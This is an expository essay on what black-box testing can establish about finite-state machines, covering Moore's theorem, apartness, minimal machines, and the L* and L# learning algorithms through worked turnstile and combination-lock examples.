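# What black-box testing can establish about a system with more internal states than the tester

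## Black boxes, states and testers

In black-box testing, the tester chooses a system's inputs and records its outputs without seeing the circuit or program code that connects them. Engineers test communication protocols, control systems and inherited software this way. The system nearly always has more internal states than the tester's model allows for, and the theory of black-box testing is largely about what the tester can still conclude.

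The theory starts from a simplified machine. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott (1959) described a box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a question as a string of symbols and presses a button to end it, and a light shows "yes" or "no". The description leaves out wires, tubes and relays, and keeps only a set of internal states and a table of moves from one state to the next. The number of states matters a great deal to a tester who can ask only a limited number of questions, though Rabin and Scott, who granted that a real machine may have billions, called the number "not important from the theoretical standpoint" so long as it is finite.

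### A machine with two states

For a tester, a state is everything about a system's past that can still affect its future outputs. A finite-state machine is a system with finitely many states, one of which is the start state, and two rules. The next-state rule determines the next state from the current state and input, and the output rule determines the output from the same pair. Both rules are deterministic, so the same input in the same state always produces the same next state and output.

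Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, illustrate the definition with a turnstile. It has two states, locked (L) and unlocked (U), and starts in L. Its inputs are c (a coin) and p (a push on the bar). The output N means nothing visible happens.

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | c | N | U |
| L | p | locked | L |
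| U | c | N | U |
| U | p | free | L |

The table specifies the machine completely. For example, the input sequence pcp produces the outputs locked, N, free. A coin changes the state without changing anything the tester can see, and only a later push reveals the difference. This is usual in black-box testing, where the tester has to infer a state from what the system does afterwards.

Machines of this type, which give an output at every step, are called Mealy machines. Rabin and Scott's machines give a single yes or no at the end of the input, but this is mostly a difference in how results are recorded.

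### Queries and resets

The tester's basic operation is the output query, which means running one input sequence from the start state and recording the outputs. Running a second query assumes that the tester has a reset to return the system to the start state. In *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine*, Hierons defines a reliable reset as an input that takes the system to its start state from any state.

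Although resets are easy to assume, they can be awkward to obtain. Hierons points out that each one may need a person to intervene, and that for some systems a reset is hard to build at all. Resets also split one long test into several short ones, and some faults involving extra states appear only in a long test. But if part of a machine has no path back to the rest, only a reset lets the tester revisit the other states.

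A push works as a reset for the turnstile, since it always ends in L, but only someone who already has the table knows that. If a tester finds the turnstile in an unknown state and inserts a coin, they can no longer find out which state it was in, because a coin produces N from either state and leaves the machine in U. A push would have revealed the state. In other machines, every choice of inputs risks losing this information. Yannakakis (2006), in lecture slides on testing, notes that a tester who knows a machine's full table may still have no way to identify its unknown starting state, even when every two states differ in their behaviour. With a reliable reset to a fixed start state, an unlucky choice of input wastes only one query.

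### The observation tree and apart states

An observation tree records everything a tester has learned from output queries. Its root is the start state. Each input tried from a node leads to a new node along a branch labelled with the output. Two queries that begin with the same inputs share a path until their inputs differ.

Vaandrager and Melse build a tree for the turnstile from five queries: cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. The tree has 17 nodes, including the root, but the turnstile has only two states, so each node stands for one of those two. Each node records only how the tester reached it, so the tester does not know which nodes stand for the same state.

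The tester can tell some nodes apart for certain. A push gives "locked" at the root and "free" after one coin. The machine is deterministic, so the root and the node after c cannot be the same state. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, call two states apart if the tester has tried some input sequence from both and the outputs differed. That sequence, here the single input p, is the witness. They prove that nodes which are apart in the tree always correspond to different states of the hidden machine. Later queries never change this result, because the witness stays in the tree. If a tester finds seven nodes of which every two are apart, the system has at least seven states.

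Two nodes that are not apart may still represent different states, because the tester may not have tried a sequence that separates them. For example, a faulty turnstile might behave normally except that three coins in a row buy two passages instead of one. It has four states, and it gives the right outputs on all five queries above. In the tree, the node after one coin and the node after three coins are not apart, since the only thing tried after three coins is a single push, which gives "free" in both places. The query cccpp would separate them, but a tester who skipped it would see no sign in the results that anything was missing.

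This asymmetry affects even the best choice of query. Vaandrager and colleagues show that if a sequence separates two nodes, running it from any other node will rule out a match with at least one of them. In the turnstile, a push after two coins gives "free", so the node reached by two coins cannot be the locked state. It could be the unlocked state the tester already knows, or a new state that also gives "free" after a single push.

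Testers sometimes extend apartness by adding outside knowledge. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) also counts two states as apart when one has responded to a sequence without an error and a reference description of the system rules out that sequence from the other. This saves a query, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the reference, whereas ordinary apartness rests on outputs the tester has seen.

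### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are equivalent if their start states are. No output query can distinguish equivalent machines, so a tester can at best identify a system up to equivalence.

Suppose the turnstile also contains a coin counter that runs up to 999,999, returns to zero, and affects neither the lock nor any output. The device now has two million internal configurations, but it still behaves like the same two-state turnstile. The counter may matter to the owner, but a tester cannot detect it by pushing the turnstile or inserting coins. For this reason, Yannakakis poses the problem of identifying an unknown machine only for machines that contain no two equivalent states.

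Every behaviour that a finite-state machine can produce belongs to exactly one such trimmed machine, apart from the names of the states. The reason also shows what "state" means to a tester. A history is an input sequence that the system may have received so far. Two histories x and y are in the same class if every continuation z produces the same outputs after x as after y. The turnstile has infinitely many histories but only two classes: histories that end in a coin, and all the others, including the empty one.

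These classes can serve as the states of a machine:

- The start state is the class of the empty history.
- On input a, the class of x goes to the class of xa. It does not matter which member of the class one picks: if no continuation separates x from y, then none separates xa from ya, since any z that did so would give a continuation az that separates x from y.
- The output is whatever the system outputs on a after x, which is again the same for every member of the class.

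No machine with this behaviour can have fewer states. If two histories lead a machine to the same state, it behaves the same way afterwards, so the histories belong to one class. Each state is reached only by histories from a single class, and the machine therefore needs at least one state per class. A machine with exactly that many states has one for each class, and the behaviour determines all its outputs and transitions, so the smallest machine is unique.

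Rabin and Scott prove the result for machines with yes-or-no outputs and credit the main idea to the mathematician Anil Nerode. They also show that no finite machine can output "yes" for exactly the strings made of some number of zeros, a one, and then the same number of zeros. After three zeros, the continuation "one, three zeros" leads to a yes, but after four zeros it leads to a no. Any two different numbers of zeros can be distinguished in this way, so there are infinitely many classes.

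The definition of equivalence covers infinitely many input sequences, but a finite test can settle it when both machines' tables are known. Rabin and Scott show that if two yes-or-no machines with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some input shorter than m times n symbols, so it is enough to check every input below that length. A black-box tester has the table of its own model but not of the system, so it does not know n. Edward Moore's 1956 theorem shows that without some assumption about the system, no finite set of tests is enough.

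### Three ways for a tester to be smaller

"The system is larger than the tester" can mean at least three things, and a tester can be small in one respect and large in the others. For example, a data centre that may run just three queries is small only in its number of queries. The three kinds of smallness lead to different theorems, and a guarantee for one implies little about the others.

The tester's hypothesis, its current model of the system, may have fewer states than the system, as is normal while the tester is still learning. Suppose a tester has tried one coin and one push at the turnstile, each from the start. The results fit a one-state hypothesis in which a coin always gives N and a push always gives "locked", but the query cp refutes it. Vaandrager and colleagues build their hypotheses only from tree nodes that are pairwise apart, so their hypotheses never have more states than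 the system's smallest machine and may have far fewer. Vaandrager and Melse observe that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so twenty variables that the tester has overlooked could multiply that number by about a million. The theorems here concern which wrong hypotheses a given set of tests would expose, and they typically need an assumption about how many extra states there are or how deep in the system they lie. They don't limit the tester's own equipment, and its computer may have room for the whole observation tree and much more.

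A tester whose memory has few states cannot keep the tree at all. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) studied an observer who must decide which of two probability distributions is generating a stream of data, and who can carry only an integer from 1 to m from one observation to the next. This observer is itself a finite-state machine. In the notation of *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023), its memory moves from T<sub>n−1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub> = f(T<sub>n−1</sub>, X<sub>n</sub>) after observation X<sub>n</sub>, and its current decision is g(T<sub>n</sub>).

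Berg and colleagues distinguish sample complexity from memory complexity. Sample complexity is the smallest number of observations that brings the error down to a chosen level when memory is unlimited. Memory complexity is the smallest number of memory states that does so when observations are unlimited. An observer with fewer memory states than that cannot reach the chosen error level by watching for longer, whereas a tester with a small hypothesis may need only another query. How the two resources trade off when both are limited is mostly unknown, and Berg and colleagues know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the full curve. These results should be applied to machines with care, because the observer in this work chooses no inputs and the source has no internal state, as each observation is independent of the last.

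Finally, a system may be fully learnable in principle but require more queries or computing time than the tester has. In the worst case, the number of output queries in the learning method of Vaandrager and colleagues grows mainly with the number of possible inputs times the square of the number of states. For a system with two inputs and a million states, that product is two trillion, and two trillion queries would take about sixty years at a thousand a second. This is only a rough guide, since the formula leaves out constant factors and gives an upper limit for one method, not a minimum for all methods.

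A tester who has a machine's full table may still lack the computing time to decide whether any strategy can identify the machine's unknown starting state, even though the decision requires no queries. Yannakakis reports that a computer can decide this in time proportional to dn log n, for n states and d inputs, if each input may depend on the outputs so far. If the tester must fix the whole sequence in advance, the decision is PSPACE-complete, and every known general method for such problems can take exponentially long.

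## Deciding what a finite set of tests can prove

Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite-state machine S and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given exactly the same outputs but that some further query would distinguish from S. This holds even if the experiment consists of many output queries with a reset before each. Moore concluded that no experiments on a completely unknown machine can identify it among all finite-state machines (quoted in Fields, 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*).

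Suppose S has n states and the longest query in the experiment has N inputs. The proof builds the other machine from N + 1 copies of S, numbered 0 to N, and starts it in copy 0. Before copy N, each input produces the output S would give and moves the machine to the corresponding state of the next copy, so the copy number counts the inputs since the reset. In copy N, every input produces a wrong output. The experiment never shows this, because no query has an input left when it reaches copy N, but any query with N + 1 inputs would. The new machine has at most n(N + 1) states.

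For the two-state turnstile and the five tests cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp, this construction gives a wrong machine with twelve states, but a smaller one can also pass. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves that some wrong machine with at most (s + 1)n states always passes, where s is the length of the shortest test that isn't the beginning of another test in the suite. Here that test is ppp, so s = 3 and some wrong machine with at most eight states passes all five tests.

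A faulty turnstile with six states can pass all five tests. For example, it might open without payment if the first four inputs after a reset are all pushes. It needs four states to count those pushes and two for normal operation, and it passes because none of the tests begins with four pushes. The tester can add pppp to the suite, but a turnstile that opens on the fifth push instead would still pass.

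### A turnstile that swallows a coin

An ordinary bug can hide in the same way, even though these machines look contrived. The five-state turnstile below adapts an example by Vaandrager and Melse. Each cell gives the output and the next state. L and U are the two states of the correct turnstile.

| State | Coin (c) | Push (p) |
|---|---|---|
| L′ (start) | N, to U′ | locked, to L |
| U′ | N, to U | free, to L″ |
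| L″ | N, to L | locked, to L |
| L | N, to U | locked, to L |
| U | N, to U | free, to L |

If the first visitor after a reset pays and walks through, and the next visitor also pays, the turnstile takes the second coin but stays locked. The sequence cpcp produces N, free, N, locked instead of the correct N, free, N, free. The turnstile works properly from then on, and on every sequence that does not begin with cpcp.

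The machine passes all five tests. One of them, pcpcp, contains cpcp, but its first push has already moved the machine to L, where it behaves correctly. After that push, no further input can reveal the fault, because no sequence of coins and pushes leads back to L′. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, reports that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called states "inaccessible" if an experimenter cannot return to them at will, and thought them very common in practice.

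### A minimum but no maximum

Suppose the tester now runs cpcp as a sixth test. The wrong output proves that the turnstile has a fault. It also raises the proven minimum number of states from two to five. The next table lists five nodes of the observation tree, with the outputs that the six tests produced from each.

| Inputs so far | Output of a push | Longer sequence tried from here |
|---|---|---|
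| none | locked | cpcp: N, free, N, locked |
| p | locked | cpcp: N, free, N, free |
| cp | locked | cp: N, locked |
| c | free | pcp: free, N, locked |
| pc | free | pcp: free, N, free |

A push separates the first three nodes from the last two, and pcp separates the last two from each other. Among the first three, applying cp gives "N, locked" at the node reached by cp and "N, free" at the other two, which cpcp then separates. These tests separate all ten pairs of nodes, so the system has at least five states.

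No test result could show that the machine has at most five states. Moore's construction works on the five-state machine as it does on the two-state one, producing a larger machine that fits all six tests. Fields describes the same asymmetry for physical systems in general: finite observations can establish that a system has certain degrees of freedom, but not that it has no others. He adds that we can still build models and design experiments around them, but that we shouldn't treat a model as complete because it fits everything so far.

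One wrong output proves that the system has a fault, but correct outputs prove only that it handles the input sequences tested correctly.

Even the minimum depends on assumptions. If the coin sensor fails at random, a turnstile with two states could produce all six results. So could two turnstiles with two states each, if someone swapped them between tests. Fields argues that Moore's theorem covers this case too, since no finite record can show that every output came from the same system. The tester has to know from elsewhere that the system is deterministic, that the resets work and that nobody has replaced the device.

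### What a limit on size buys

A tester who knows that the system has at most m states can limit the length of the tests, because two machines with n and m states that are not equivalent always differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs.

Two machines with n and m states are equivalent if, from their start states, they give the same outputs on every sequence of n + m − 1 inputs. To see why, we can pool the states of both machines and group them by the outputs they give on single inputs. We then split the groups using sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. If moving from k inputs to k + 1 splits nothing, no later step does either, because a sequence of k + 2 inputs is one input followed by k + 1 others, and those k + 1 inputs can't separate any states that k inputs left together. Every step before that point adds at least one group. The n + m states can form at most n + m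 groups, so the splitting ends after at most n + m − 1 steps. If the two start states are still in the same group, the machines are equivalent.

No formula smaller than n + m − 1 gives enough inputs to distinguish every pair of machines with n and m states that behave differently. For example, it takes m inputs, or 1 + m − 1, to distinguish a one-state machine that always outputs 0 from an m-state machine that outputs its first 1 on the m-th input.

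If the turnstile has at most five states, sequences of 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 inputs are enough to test it. There are 64 sequences of six coins and pushes, and a turnstile that passes all 64 is correct. The limit also helps a tester who has no specification. Any two machines with at most five states that behave differently will differ within nine inputs, so the outputs on all 512 sequences of nine inputs determine the behaviour completely. The tester can then work out the smallest machine that produces this behaviour, including how many states it has.

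The number of states a device can have is often easy to bound, because its memory has a known capacity, but the bound is rarely small enough for exhaustive testing. For the turnstile, each additional state doubles the number of sequences. A device whose only memory is a single byte can have 256 states, so exhaustive testing would require more than 10<sup>77</sup> sequences of 257 inputs. A well-chosen test suite can be much smaller. Vaandrager and Melse note that the five turnstile tests expose every wrong machine with up to three states, where exhaustive testing would use sixteen sequences. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

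### The combination lock

The combination lock, an example that Vaandrager and Melse trace to Moore, shows that no method can avoid this growth altogether.

One example is a lock with ten keys, a six-digit code and seven states. It outputs "open" after the digit that completes the correct code and "closed" after every other digit. Six of the states record how many correct digits the lock has received since the reset, from zero to five. The lock enters the seventh state after a mistake or after opening, and then outputs "closed" until the next reset.

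The tester wants to know whether the device is a lock of this type or a dummy that never opens. A dummy has one state and a lock has seven, so the formula guarantees that some sequence of at most seven inputs will distinguish them. The lock's six-digit code is one such sequence, but the tester doesn't know it. There are a million possible locks, one for each code, and a single query can open only one of them, because after a wrong digit the rest of the query can't open the lock. After 999,999 failures, the device could still be the remaining lock. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, since every answer so far has been "closed". Any method that is certain to distinguish the dummy from all these locks therefore needs up to a million queries.

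At a thousand queries a second, a million queries take about seventeen minutes. Trying every code on a twelve-digit lock, which has only six more states than a six-digit lock, would take about 32 years.

The lock is hard to test because its states all give the same output until the tester has entered the whole code correctly. If it clicked after each correct digit, it would still have seven states, but the tester could find the code one digit at a time, with at most ten tries for each digit and sixty in all. A tester who knows a limit on the number of states can work out when to stop testing, but still doesn't know which inputs to try first.

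### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Given enough time, a tester who knows the maximum number of states a system can have can determine its behaviour completely, but may still not know how it works. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby considered machines that work differently, such as a mechanical device and an electrical one, but respond identically to every input. In a passage that Nizami quotes, he wrote that if someone covers the central parts, the machines are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests applied". This goes further than Moore's theorem, in which the wrong machine always fails some longer test.

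Machines can also differ in how their states are arranged. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes two ten-state machines with a single input. Every state of one machine has a counterpart in the other that produces the same outputs forever, but the states of the two machines can't be matched so that the transitions correspond as well. Both machines reduce to the same smallest machine, so a tester can't tell which of the two is in the box.

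Whether two systems behave alike depends on which outputs the tester records. Fields gives the example of an observer with only a Geiger counter, which typically reads 3 counts per second both at one metre from a certain cobalt source and at two metres from a caesium source four times as active. An observer who could also record the direction of the Geiger counter or the distance between readings might distinguish the two sources. Similarly, the turnstile's hidden coin counter might affect how much electricity the device uses. If it does, and the tester measures electricity use, the coin counter becomes part of the turnstile's observed behaviour.

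The gap between behaviour and mechanism matters most when the claim is about the mechanism itself. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block made this point about intelligence by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. People wrote the table in advance, with a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. Within that length, the machine would pass Turing's test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block argued that it would still have no intelligence of its own, because the intelligence in its replies is that of the people who wrote the table. Such a table is an observation tree turned into a machine, with a separate state for every history.

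Stuart Shieber's reply, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), adds the assumption that no real machine could store a table for even a fairly short conversation. If the judge chooses each of thirty remarks from only a thousand possibilities, there are 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real machine that passes must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way. Shieber argued that, given this physical limit on storage, success in the test can again support a conclusion about intelligence.

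The two arguments are less opposed than they seem. Block was asking what intelligence is, so a machine that is possible in principle is enough for his argument, even if nobody could build it. A tester is usually asking about an actual machine, and may use anything they know about its size.

But a storage limit rules out a table only if the builder can't predict the questions. A table with sixteen entries, one for each node of the observation tree below the root, is enough to pass all five turnstile tests, and a builder who had seen the tests could easily make a device containing nothing else. Even when the questions are unpredictable, the tester learns only that the system has some compact way of producing its answers. Ashby's mechanical and electrical devices may both be compact, so a storage limit doesn't help the tester choose between them.

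The table below lists what different claims require, where n is the number of states in the specification and m is an upper bound on the number of states in the system. All the claims depend on the tester's records being accurate and the resets working.

| Claim | Evidence from tests | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a fault | One wrong output | None |
| The system has at least k states | k nodes of the observation tree, every two of them apart | The system is deterministic, and the same system answered every query |
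| The system is correct for the first N inputs after a reset | Correct outputs on every sequence of N inputs | The system is deterministic and does not change between tests |
| The system has no faults | Correct outputs on every sequence of n + m − 1 inputs | As above, and the system has at most m states |
| The system's smallest equivalent machine has exactly k states | Outputs on every sequence of 2m − 1 inputs | As above, and the system has at most m states |
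| Faults are rare in use | Few or no wrong outputs on a random sample of tests | The sample follows the same distribution as the inputs in use |
| The system does not rely on a complete lookup table | Good answers to long and varied sequences of questions | The table would exceed the system's storage, and the builder could not predict the questions |
| The system works by one particular mechanism | Outputs alone are never enough | Outside knowledge excludes every other mechanism with the same behaviour |

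## Learning a model by asking questions

A tester without a specification has to build a model of the system before checking anything. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, described this task as a game between a learner, who cannot see inside the system, and a teacher, who knows exactly how it behaves.

The tester acts as the learner and can ask a teacher output queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the tester proposes a hypothesis. If it is equivalent to the system, the teacher says yes and the process ends. Otherwise the teacher gives a counterexample, an input sequence on which the system and the hypothesis produce different outputs. Because the process ends only with a correct hypothesis, the remaining question is how many queries the tester needs.

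If time didn't matter, a tester could learn the machine from equivalence queries alone by listing every finite-state machine and proposing each in turn until one was right. But according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no method that uses only equivalence queries can learn all such machines in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Angluin's method, L*, uses both membership and equivalence queries and runs in polynomial time.

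In L*, the tester keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns. The tester treats two histories as the same state until their rows differ in some column. L#, a method by Vaandrager and colleagues, uses the observation tree instead, and the tester adds a state to the model only after proving that it differs from all the others.

### L# on the turnstile

The tester marks out two parts of the observation tree, a basis and a frontier. Every two nodes in the basis are apart, so each one stands for a different state of the system. At the start, the basis contains only the root. The frontier contains every node that is one input beyond the basis. The tester then applies the first of these rules that fits, and repeats:

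1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, move it into the basis.
2. If there is an input that the tester has not tried from some basis node, try it.
3. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, take the witness that separates those two and run it from the frontier node. The result rules out at least one of them.
4. Otherwise, each frontier node matches exactly one basis node. Build a hypothesis by sending each branch that leads to a frontier node to the matching basis node instead, and ask an equivalence query.

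On the correct two-state turnstile, the procedure runs as follows.

| Query | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Output: c | N | c joins the frontier |
| Output: p | locked | p joins the frontier |
| Equivalence: one state | No: cp gives N, free | c joins the basis, and cp the frontier |
| Output: cc | N, N | cc joins the frontier |
| Output: pp | locked, locked | p matches the root |
| Output: ccp | N, N, free | cc matches c |
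| Output: cpp | N, free, locked | cp matches the root |
| Equivalence: two states | Yes | The model is complete |

After the first two queries, no output distinguishes either frontier node from the root. The hypothesis therefore sends both branches back to the root, which makes it a one-state turnstile that never opens. The counterexample cp refutes this hypothesis because a push after one coin gives "free". A push at the root gives "locked", so the node c is apart from the root and joins the basis.

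The tester now has two basis nodes and a witness that tells them apart, which is a single push. One push from each of the three frontier nodes rules out one of its two possible matches. The resulting hypothesis, which has a locked state and an unlocked state, is correct. The whole run takes six output queries and two equivalence queries.

The teacher could have given a much longer counterexample, such as eight coins and a push. This would prove that the node after eight coins is apart from the root, but that node is well beyond the frontier, so the tester would still have to find the branch where the hypothesis is wrong. L# does this with a form of bisection that goes back to *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1993). According to the one-state hypothesis, four coins lead back to the start, so the tester can skip the first four coins and run the rest.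 The turnstile outputs "free", which proves that the node after four coins is also apart from the root. Running ccp and then cp narrows the mistake down to the node after one coin, which is on the frontier.

In larger machines, the tester replaces the first half of the counterexample with a short route to the state that half reaches in the hypothesis. If the machine and the hypothesis still disagree, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The tester keeps halving the search in this way, so doubling the length of a counterexample adds only about one query. In the original L*, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length.

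### Why the hypothesis is never too large

A hypothesis has one state for each basis node, so it never has more states than the smallest machine with the system's behaviour.

A hypothesis that the teacher rejects has fewer states than the smallest machine that behaves like the system. If the basis already contained a node for every state of that machine, each frontier node would have to match one of these nodes. The tester has ruled out all but one, so every branch of the hypothesis would lead to the right state and the teacher would accept it. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used the proof assistant Agda, which checks each step of a proof, to verify that any machine that fits the observations but behaves differently from the hypothesis has more states than the hypothesis. So until the last round, the tester's model is smaller than the system, and each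 counterexample proves that the system has at least one more state than the hypothesis it refutes.

The tester matches a frontier node to a basis node by elimination, showing only that it differs from all the other basis nodes. This is valid if every state of the system is already in the basis. A tester who knows that the turnstile has at most two states can therefore skip the last equivalence query. Without that limit, the same six outputs don't rule out a third state.

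### What learning costs

Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# needs on the order of kn<sup>2</sup> + n log m output queries to learn a system with n states and k inputs, when each counterexample is at most m inputs long.

The first term comes from identifying the kn transitions, one for each combination of state and input. The tester needs one query to see each transition and at most n − 1 more to rule out all but one of the basis nodes it could lead to, so the total is at most kn + kn(n − 1) = kn<sup>2</sup>. The second term comes from bisecting counterexamples, which takes about log m queries each. There are at most n − 1 counterexamples, because each adds at least one node to the basis.

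Vaandrager and colleagues also give n − 1 as the limit on equivalence queries. In their proof they count only the queries that the teacher answers with a counterexample, so the final query, answered "yes", can bring the total to n, as it does for the turnstile.

For a machine with 55 states and 13 inputs, there are 715 transitions, and kn<sup>2</sup> is 39,325. If the longest counterexample has 1,000 inputs, bisecting up to 54 counterexamples at about ten queries each adds another 540. Wissmann's proof gives an exact limit on the total number of queries of both types:

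(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log<sub>2</sub> m⌉ + 1

For this machine the limit is 43,681 queries, which would take less than a minute at a thousand queries a second. The same limit holds if the tester sees only the last output of each query.

The actual number is usually much lower. Vaandrager and colleagues tested their method on a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which manages internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. They had no teacher, so they used a testing program to search for counterexamples. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

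| Method | Hypotheses proposed | Output queries for learning | Output queries for testing hypotheses | All inputs and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L# | 30.4 | 5,201 | 41,170 | 886,718 |
| L# with adaptive sequences | 34.7 | 2,529 | 45,875 | 956,574 |
| L* with bisection | 14.6 | 9,733 | 23,210 | 653,799 |

Plain L# needed about an eighth of the queries that the formula allows, and the adaptive version needed about half as many as plain L#. In an adaptive sequence, the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous output, so one query can often separate a frontier node from several basis nodes.

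But learning accounted for only about a tenth of the output queries in plain L#, and the rest went into testing hypotheses. L* used the most queries for learning and still had the lowest total. It proposed far fewer hypotheses, so its extra learning queries probably uncovered states that the other methods found only through counterexamples. On a 66-state model of an SSH server, which handles secure remote logins, though, L* needed slightly more inputs and resets in total than L#. Still, a tester without a teacher can save queries on learning and end up with a higher total.

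A learner can also run out of storage. The first version of L# could learn machines with hundreds of states, but it failed on control software with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

### Learning without resets

All these numbers are for a system that is reset before every output query. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, points out that resetting software that runs on a simulated phone or other device may mean restarting the whole simulator. His algorithm uses fewer resets but longer queries.

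Rivest and Schapire showed how to learn a model without resets, using homing sequences. A homing sequence is an input sequence whose outputs identify the state the machine ends up in, which may be different each time. Consider a lamp with a single button, which outputs "on" when a press turns it on and "off" when a press turns it off. No number of presses brings the lamp to the same state regardless of where it started, so the button can't serve as a reset. But one press is a homing sequence, because the output shows whether the lamp is now on or off. The tester can press the button before each experiment and keep separate records for the two starting states.

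This helps only with states that the tester can reach again. As Frohme notes, learning without resets often requires a strongly connected system, in which some input sequence leads from any state to any other. The turnstile that swallows a coin isn't strongly connected. If the tester's first input is a push, the turnstile enters a set of states in which it works correctly, and it can't leave them without a reset. The tester would then learn the two-state model of a correct turnstile. That model would describe everything the turnstile can do from that point on, but it would be wrong about the second paying visitor after the next reset.

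Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, learn a system without resets or equivalence queries by assuming that it has a small cover time, which is roughly how long a random walk takes to visit every state. This assumption partly replaces the teacher, since after a long enough walk the tester can expect to have visited every state. It would be a poor assumption for a system with a state that few input sequences reach.

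### Learning from existing records or with advice

Some testers have only a log of past inputs and outputs. If every visitor on record paid before pushing, the turnstile's log shows the inputs cpcpcp... and the outputs N, free, N, free... A one-state machine that opens on every push fits this log, so no analysis of it could reveal the locked state. A tester who can choose inputs would find that state with a single push after a reset. Even when a log contains enough information, finding the smallest machine that fits it can be computationally hard.

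A tester may also know something about the system before starting. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) expresses this knowledge as rewrite rules for machines with yes-or-no outputs. Suppose the tester wants to know which input sequences leave the turnstile unlocked. The rules cc → c and pc → c mean that replacing cc or pc with c anywhere in a sequence should never change the answer, because once someone inserts a coin, the earlier inputs no longer matter.

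Their program uses the rules in two ways:

- Before an output query, it shortens the sequence as far as the rules allow. If the tester already has the answer for the shortened sequence, no query is necessary. This requires that every sequence has a single shortest form, whichever order the program applies the rules in.
- Before an equivalence query, it checks whether the two sides of each rule lead to the same state from every state of the hypothesis. If they don't, the program constructs two sequences for which the system must give the same answer but the hypothesis gives different ones. A single output query then shows which of the two is a counterexample.

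In Fica and Otop's experiments, the advice greatly reduced the number of queries. They argue that better query strategies alone can't reduce it as much, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of states, and the tester needs enough information to pick out one of them. Advice supplies some of that information without queries.

However, they warn that wrong advice can prevent the tester from learning the right model. The rule pc → c is true of the correct turnstile but false of the one that swallows a coin, which a push opens after c but not after cpc. A tester using the rules would shorten cpc to c, reuse the earlier answer and never run the one query that shows the fault.

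### What a counterexample is worth

Angluin (1981), in *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages*, showed that even when a tester knows how many states a system has, the number of queries needed to identify it using output queries alone can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does for the combination lock.

A teacher who only says whether a hypothesis is correct, without giving a counterexample, doesn't solve this problem. Angluin sketched the argument in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), and Wissmann has since verified it in Agda. Consider locks with two keys and a code of 20 presses. Each lock has 21 states, and there are 1,048,576 possible codes. An output query tries one code. A hypothesis can be equivalent to at most one of the locks, so a "no" also rules out at most one code. In the worst case, the tester has to rule out nearly all the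 codes one at a time.

If the teacher gives counterexamples, the tester can begin by proposing a device that never opens. The teacher can refute this only with an input sequence that opens the lock, and that sequence contains the code. By Wissmann's formula, the tester needs at most 1,497 queries in total to learn the complete model if no counterexample is longer than 32 inputs.

L* and L# therefore need a moderate number of queries only when a teacher already knows where the system and the hypothesis differ. A tester who has to find the counterexamples faces the original search again, and the formula for learning doesn't count the tests that search needs.

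### A black box has no teacher

A tester can answer an output query by running the system, but no amount of black-box testing can fully answer an equivalence query. A "yes" means that the model matches the system on infinitely many input sequences, and by Moore's theorem every finite set of tests is passed by some wrong machine. Frohme draws the same conclusion from Moore's work and notes that, in practice, testers replace each equivalence query with many output queries.

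If one of these queries reveals a difference, the tester has a counterexample and can use it as if a teacher had supplied it. If none does, the tester knows only that these tests found no difference. The proof that the hypothesis has no more states than the system still holds, because it depends only on outputs the tester has seen. The claim that the hypothesis is correct, however, depends on how well the tester chose the tests.

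Searching for counterexamples is also the main practical obstacle. Vaandrager and colleagues cite an attempt to learn the interface protocols of 202 software components at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. The attempt succeeded for 134 of them within the time limit, and one of the main conclusions was that checking hypotheses kept the method from scaling up.

Even a perfect teacher would not help if the system had infinitely many states. In Rabin and Scott's example, the system accepts only strings made up of some number of zeros, a one, and the same number of zeros again. The teacher would refute every finite-state hypothesis about it, however large. Wissmann compares this to a number-guessing game in which the teacher always replies "too low". After any finite number of guesses, the player can't tell whether the secret number is very large or doesn't exist.

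### Two states where there are five

The turnstile that swallows a coin has five states, but it gives the same outputs as the correct turnstile on the six output queries in the L# run above and on the counterexample cp. The tester therefore arrives at the same two-state hypothesis, which is wrong for this turnstile.

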